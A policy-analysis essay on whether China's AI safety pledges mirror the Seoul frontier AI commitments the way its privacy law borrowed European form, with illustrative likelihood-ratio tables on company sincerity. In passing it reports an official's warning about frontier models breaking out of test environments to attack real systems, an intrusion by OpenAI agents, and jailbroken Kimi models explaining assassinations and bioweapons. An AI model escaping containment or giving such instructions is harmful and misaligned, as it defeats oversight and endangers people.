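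So far, only Western companies have abandoned a public promise to pause, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent deserve little credit for this because they had made no such promise. Anthropic had published its earlier policy, so anyone could compare it with Version 3.0 and object. If DeepSeek has an internal rule for holding back a dangerous model, it could drop the rule without anyone outside the company knowing.

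## Whether the privacy precedent carries over to AI safety

The argument from the privacy law to the AI pledges has three premises: that China gave the PIPL a European form but kept the state's own priorities, that the Chinese AI pledges show the same features, and that the causes that shaped the privacy law also apply to AI. If all three are true, Chinese safety pledges are likely to keep resembling Western ones but give way to domestic ends, such as growth and state control, whenever the two conflict.

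Li and Chen argue for the claim about the privacy law, but the enforcement record supports it much better for state bodies than for companies. They published in June 2024, six months before the Chinese pledges, so they cannot have fitted their theory to the pledges. They suggest the theory may also explain privacy laws elsewhere in the Global South, but they do not extend it to AI pledges.

Published work only partly supports the rest of the argument. Singer and AI Frontiers both observe that the pledges resemble the Seoul commitments, and Singer points out that the red lines are missing. Neither compares the pledges with the PIPL. The claim that the same causes produced both texts is an inference, as is the conclusion, and none of these writers draws either one.

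### Five predictions

If the pledges follow the PIPL's pattern, they will probably be vague where the Seoul text is strictest, contain extra clauses on security, and not cover the state's own conduct. A body linked to a ministry will probably supervise them, and they will probably diverge from the Seoul text over time.

The pledges were already public when these predictions could first be made, so most of the predictions test only how well the pattern fits existing text. Only the prediction about drift concerns later events. Any feature the Chinese pledges share with the Seoul text is also weak evidence, because it does not distinguish them from Western pledges.

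| Prediction | Chinese pledges | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| Vague where the model is strictest | Met | Partly met |
| Extra security clauses | Met, but none on national security | Partly met, for model weights |
| Supervision linked to a ministry | Met in practice, not in the text | Partly met, through home governments |
| Silence on the state's own conduct | Met | Met |
| Later drift from the model | Unmet so far | Met by several signatories |

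The Seoul text is strictest on thresholds, but on that subject the China AI Industry Alliance's text commits the Chinese signatories only to "realistic" risk baselines. Elsewhere the Alliance's text can be quite specific, requiring companies to encrypt operational data, control access to it and assign responsibilities for emergencies. The drafters could evidently write precise duties when they wanted to, which makes the vague baseline stronger evidence that they left it vague on purpose. But the clause on open-source models is just as vague, and the Seoul text has no strict rule on that subject for them to avoid.

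The Seoul text also gives companies a lot of discretion. The version published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by its safeguards or by where people will use the model. It may later change its approach if it publishes its reasons. A signatory must therefore set a threshold, but it could set a lenient one and still meet the commitment.

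**Security.** The PIPL's additions mainly serve national security, while the Chinese AI pledges add clauses on data and infrastructure that protect business secrets, users' privacy, training data and servers. Neither version of the pledges mentions national security or the control of political content. The drafters may have thought this unnecessary, since public chatbots already have to go through the CAC's filing procedure. Still, these clauses give little support to the idea that the pledges put state security first.

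**Supervision.** The Chinese text names no supervisor and submits the companies to "the oversight of all stakeholders". Their link to a ministry is through CAICT and the alliance. On paper, the Seoul commitments give governments a larger role. Companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and take account of those governments' evaluations. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Zhipu is China. The two texts differ more on who else may take part. The Seoul commitments mention independent evaluators and say companies should explain what role academics, civil society and the public play, while the Chinese pledges mention no outside assessors.

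Neither text discusses what armies, police forces or intelligence agencies do with AI. The prediction that the texts would leave out the state would come true for almost any industry pledge, because companies can hardly make promises on behalf of a ministry. The omission also fits the precedent badly, because the PIPL has a whole section on state bodies. Jia expects authoritarian governments to write privacy laws with broader exemptions than democracies do, but an industry pledge on AI needs no exemption for the state because it doesn't apply to the state.

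The July 2025 version of the pledges moved closer to the Seoul text on misuse and information sharing, but further from it on loss of control. Official language has since moved towards the dangers that the Seoul text addresses. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called in September for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

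Guo's statement does not bind any company, and two versions of a pledge are too few to show a trend. But the clearest retreat from the Seoul text so far has come from the American signatories that weakened their promises to pause. A third Chinese version that dropped the risk baselines, or made testing depend on commercial need, would show the predicted kind of drift.

The vague baseline is the only feature that clearly separates the Chinese pledges from the Seoul text in the way the precedent predicts, though CAICT's role adds some support. The pledges therefore do share the PIPL's features, but this conclusion depends heavily on one clause.

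### Shared causes

Two texts can have similar features for different reasons, so the forecast depends on whether the same causes produced both. For the PIPL, Li and Chen point to the need to pass a law quickly and make it look legitimate, the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, and the weak influence of the European market. Jia adds public anger about the abuse of personal data.

The AI pledges seem partly intended to win legitimacy abroad, since the English in CnAISDA's bilingual text is adjusted for foreign readers. The Chinese preamble calls self-discipline a key to gaining *shehui xinren* (社会信任), the trust of society, while the English calls it a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The seventh commitment promises in Chinese to help close the "intelligence divide", and the English version adds the word "global".

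Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe CnAISDA's main function as representing China in international discussions of AI. Unlike its British and American counterparts, they think, it is not set up to test advanced models independently. One of its leading figures, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. A text that foreign experts recognise is useful to such a body whether or not Chinese companies change what they do.

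Sovereignty is also a concern. In September 2026 the heads of several American companies called for slower frontier AI development. Channel NewsAsia's version of the report in The Standard quotes a *China Daily* editorial that called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook". Both are state media, and their reactions show that the Chinese state can treat a Western safety proposal as a threat to its own position. These articles are weaker evidence about the pledges, which CAICT had drafted almost two years earlier.

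Rivalry with the United States connects the two fields more directly. Li and Chen argue that heavy-handed privacy enforcement would hurt Chinese technology companies in that rivalry, so the authorities keep it "selective, deterrent and sometimes only declaratory". The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI. Singer similarly attributes the missing red lines to the government's wish to promote AI without seeming to overregulate it.

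Public anger is the cause that carries over least well to AI safety. The privacy scandals that Jia describes had victims who could complain, but the catastrophes that the frontier AI pledges address have not happened, so there is no comparable public demand behind those pledges. If Jia is right about what moves the Chinese leadership, it should act most firmly on the harms from AI that people already feel. This is roughly what it has done. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that China's binding AI rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

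So the two cases share some causes, but they also have five differences, which do not all affect the forecast in the same way.

### A statute and a voluntary pledge

Much of what makes the PIPL distinctively Chinese in practice comes from the officials who apply it. They decide which data exports may go ahead and which companies to punish. Nobody applies the AI pledges in this way, and each company interprets its own. A pledge may then serve the company's interests, such as a good reputation or good relations with the industry ministry, more than the state's.

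The best reply is that a voluntary pledge in China can be an early stage of regulation, as the alliance's earlier joint pledge was. On this view, the state's priorities would enter later, when officials turn parts of the pledges into rules. Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the new promises "particular weight". Mint observes that the government imposes many Chinese safeguards, so they don't depend on voluntary commitments.

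This difference makes the pledges more likely to look Western, since signing them requires so little. It also makes the pledges themselves less likely to serve the state, though the forecast for later regulation is unchanged. The mandatory standard on AI agent safety that China has begun drafting will therefore be a better test of the precedent than the pledges are.

### A detailed model and a thin one

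The GDPR gave the Chinese drafters definitions, rights and procedures that others had already worked out. The Seoul text is only about a page long, and a competent official could write something similar in a few days, so CAICT had little drafting time to save by borrowing from it. Li and Chen attribute two advantages to borrowing, speed and legitimacy, but only legitimacy could have mattered much in this case.

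The Seoul commitments also have no regulator and no penalties. When China borrowed from the GDPR, it left out an independent authority with the power to overrule a ministry, but the Seoul commitments never included one. With so little enforcement for any signatory, a gap between what a Chinese company promised and what it does is hard to attribute to China in particular. Zhipu, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, both missed the commitments' deadline without penalty.

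However, the Chinese drafters knew of the one demanding promise in the Seoul text, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and still left it out. This is a good reply, but it depends on a single omission, whereas Li and Chen could compare dozens of provisions in two long statutes. The prediction stays the same, but it deserves less confidence because the Seoul text offers so little to compare.

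### Limits on the state and limits on developers

A European-style privacy law, fully applied, would let an independent authority stop a ministry from using data it wanted. The Chinese leadership had an obvious reason to leave out that power. A threshold for dangerous AI restrains developers rather than ministries, and it might even strengthen the state by giving officials another justification for controlling powerful companies.

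Chinese officials also have their own reasons to worry about the dangers that thresholds address. The Standard reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Later that month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. If the government believes these warnings, it may want safety rules that work, as well as the appearance of having them.

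Chinese authorities have used the PIPL to restrain companies far more than the central state. AI thresholds would also be rules on companies, the area where Chinese practice is closest to Europe's. On this reading, the precedent suggests that China would enforce binding thresholds if it adopted them, probably through enforcement campaigns and with few published reasons for its decisions.

However, the state promotes AI as well as regulating it. Singer and colleagues write that China has increasingly treated AI as a source of growth since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Two state-owned telecoms groups back signatories of the pledges. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in both domestic and foreign policy. If the state stopped a leading model, it could lose money and weaken its position against the United States, so it has a motive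 to avoid firm thresholds even though they would not bind its own agencies.

That motive is less durable than the one behind the PIPL. A serious accident with an AI model could persuade the leadership that a halt was worth the lost growth, whereas a serious data leak would give it no reason to accept an authority that could overrule it. Of the five differences, this one weakens the prediction most. It also makes any forecast about China's position less stable, because the leadership's judgment of that trade-off can change.

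### Decades of drafts and seven months

Li and Chen trace China's efforts towards a privacy law back to a leading group on information policy set up in 2001, twenty years before the PIPL passed. In the meantime, China introduced rules on personal data in other laws, which the PIPL's drafters could build on. The Chinese AI safety pledges, by contrast, came only seven months after the Seoul commitments. Their drafters might simply have followed the Seoul text, and might have left things out because they were in a hurry.

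CAICT traces its 2026 report back to a white paper on trustworthy AI from 2021, an AI safety framework from 2022 and two reports from 2024. The 2024 report on risk governance says it drew widely on international initiatives, the efforts of individual economies and company practice, and combined them with Chinese industry's experience. CAICT had therefore been working on the subject for at least three years, and the seven months are only the interval between two documents.

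CAICT has an interest in presenting its publications as one continuous programme, but the dates alone make haste an unlikely explanation for the missing thresholds. The PIPL's history is still different in kind, because the laws that preceded it created offences, regulators and court cases that its drafters could not ignore, while CAICT's earlier reports were not binding on anyone.

The short history thus has little bearing on whether the pledges reflect domestic priorities now, but it matters more for the idea that those priorities will keep the text as it is permanently. Li and Chen's forecast relies on institutions that had developed over decades, whereas CAICT could quickly rewrite a page of pledges in either direction.

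### Developers that sell abroad

Li and Chen found that the European market had only a weak influence on the PIPL, but Chinese AI developers are in a different position because people worldwide download their models. The Standard reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion by OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

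The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe. Anu Bradford's reasoning about the Brussels Effect can be applied to these duties, but Li and Chen note only that discussion of the effect has spread to AI governance.

A developer in Hangzhou that wants to offer its best model in Europe has to assess and reduce the model's risks. A company can store and handle Europeans' personal data separately, but a dangerous ability is in the model itself. To keep the tested safeguards out of China, the developer would have to build and maintain a second version, which would usually make no sense. The assessment it pays for in Europe therefore also covers the model that its Chinese customers use. Once the developer has borne that cost, it has less reason to oppose a similar duty at home. It might even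 support one, because its domestic rivals would then have to pay as well. Company practice could lead to legislation in this way, which is the step that was missing for the PIPL.

The privacy precedent could fail to carry over in several ways. A developer can give its risk assessment to European authorities and publish nothing in China. It can also stay out of the European market, and would lose little revenue by doing so if it gives its weights away and earns most of its money at home. The Chinese government already restricts companies from giving personal information to foreign courts, and it might also object to their telling a foreign regulator what their most capable models can do. European duties do not apply to signatories that do not offer such models in Europe.

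The timing also limits the argument, because the duties began to apply eight months after the companies signed the December pledges and so explain little about the original wording. If European regulators enforce the duties, however, that will push exporters such as DeepSeek and Alibaba towards real testing, contrary to the prediction. An early sign would be a Chinese developer publishing the same safety framework it uses in Europe in Chinese for its home market.

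Concern for their reputation may lead companies to act even without a legal duty. Mint reports that Moonshot, which was not among the seventeen original signatories, began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

### What wording and conduct can show

Similar wording hardly helps to show whether a company means its pledge. Under sincere adoption, the company intends to hold back a dangerous model. Under borrowed form, it only wants to appear to. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the company is sincere, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company is not. Multiplying the odds of sincerity by this ratio gives the new odds. Similar wording has a ratio near 1, so it leaves the odds almost unchanged.

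All the numbers in the table are illustrative. It starts from even odds, a 50 per cent probability that the company is sincere.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if borrowed form | Likelihood ratio | New probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge worded like the Seoul text | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Release held back until the model passes a safety test | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
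| No release held back in this way | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 42% |
| Well-publicised delay of a fixed two weeks | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% |

Both sincere companies and those that wanted to look sincere would be happy to sign familiar wording, so the wording moves the probability of sincerity by only three points. Even if every sincere company used such wording, the likelihood ratio would rise to just under 1.2 and the probability to 54 per cent.

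Holding back a finished model is different because it loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up, so a company that did not mean its pledge would seldom do it. The result depends on how often such companies would hold back a model anyway. If they did so 10 per cent of the time instead of 3, the ratio would fall from 10 to 3 and the probability to 75 per cent, which is still far higher than the wording alone would justify. With the 3 per cent figure, a sceptic who began at 20 per cent would reach 22 per cent after reading the pledge, or 71 per cent after seeing the delay.

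The absence of a delay is weaker evidence than a delay, because a sincere company may never have built a model dangerous enough to hold back. Without a delay, the probability that the company is sincere falls only to 42 per cent.

Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 resembles the last row, because its length was fixed and it brought the company publicity. A company interested mainly in appearances could have done the same. The wish for publicity could also explain Zhipu's published test scores, so they add less evidence than they seem to. The ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent in this respect. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, so its conduct is weak evidence about companies that signed only the Chinese text.

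A company may take the pledge's promises on data security seriously, because a leak would hurt its business, and give no thought to the rest. The division into two possibilities is therefore too simple, and it is better to apply the calculation to each promise than to the whole pledge.

### A single case

The close fit that makes the PIPL a tempting precedent is also a weakness, because finding one example after looking for it reveals very little about how often China combines a foreign form with weaker limits. Suppose, again for illustration, that China had adapted a foreign rule or standard in ten comparable cases, and that each had a 30 per cent chance of following this pattern. The chance of finding at least one example would be 97 per cent, even though most cases would not follow the pattern.

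Other cases would suggest a different forecast, that Chinese AI rules will match or exceed their foreign counterparts. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adopted foreign testing methods and kept the demanding part, which is a set of red lines at which developers should stop. China also legally requires AI-generated content to be labelled, while the Seoul signatories only promised to develop ways of labelling it. Like the PIPL, these are imperfect comparisons. The laboratory's framework binds no company, and labelling also helps the state to control information.

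A fairer test would start by listing Chinese technology rules and pledges modeled on foreign ones, before checking how they turned out. For each, a researcher would identify the foreign version's most restrictive provision and record whether it limited the state or only companies, and whether China kept, weakened or dropped it. The PIPL would be a poor guide to the AI pledges if China had mostly weakened the limits on the state and kept those on companies, and a much stronger precedent if it had weakened both about equally.
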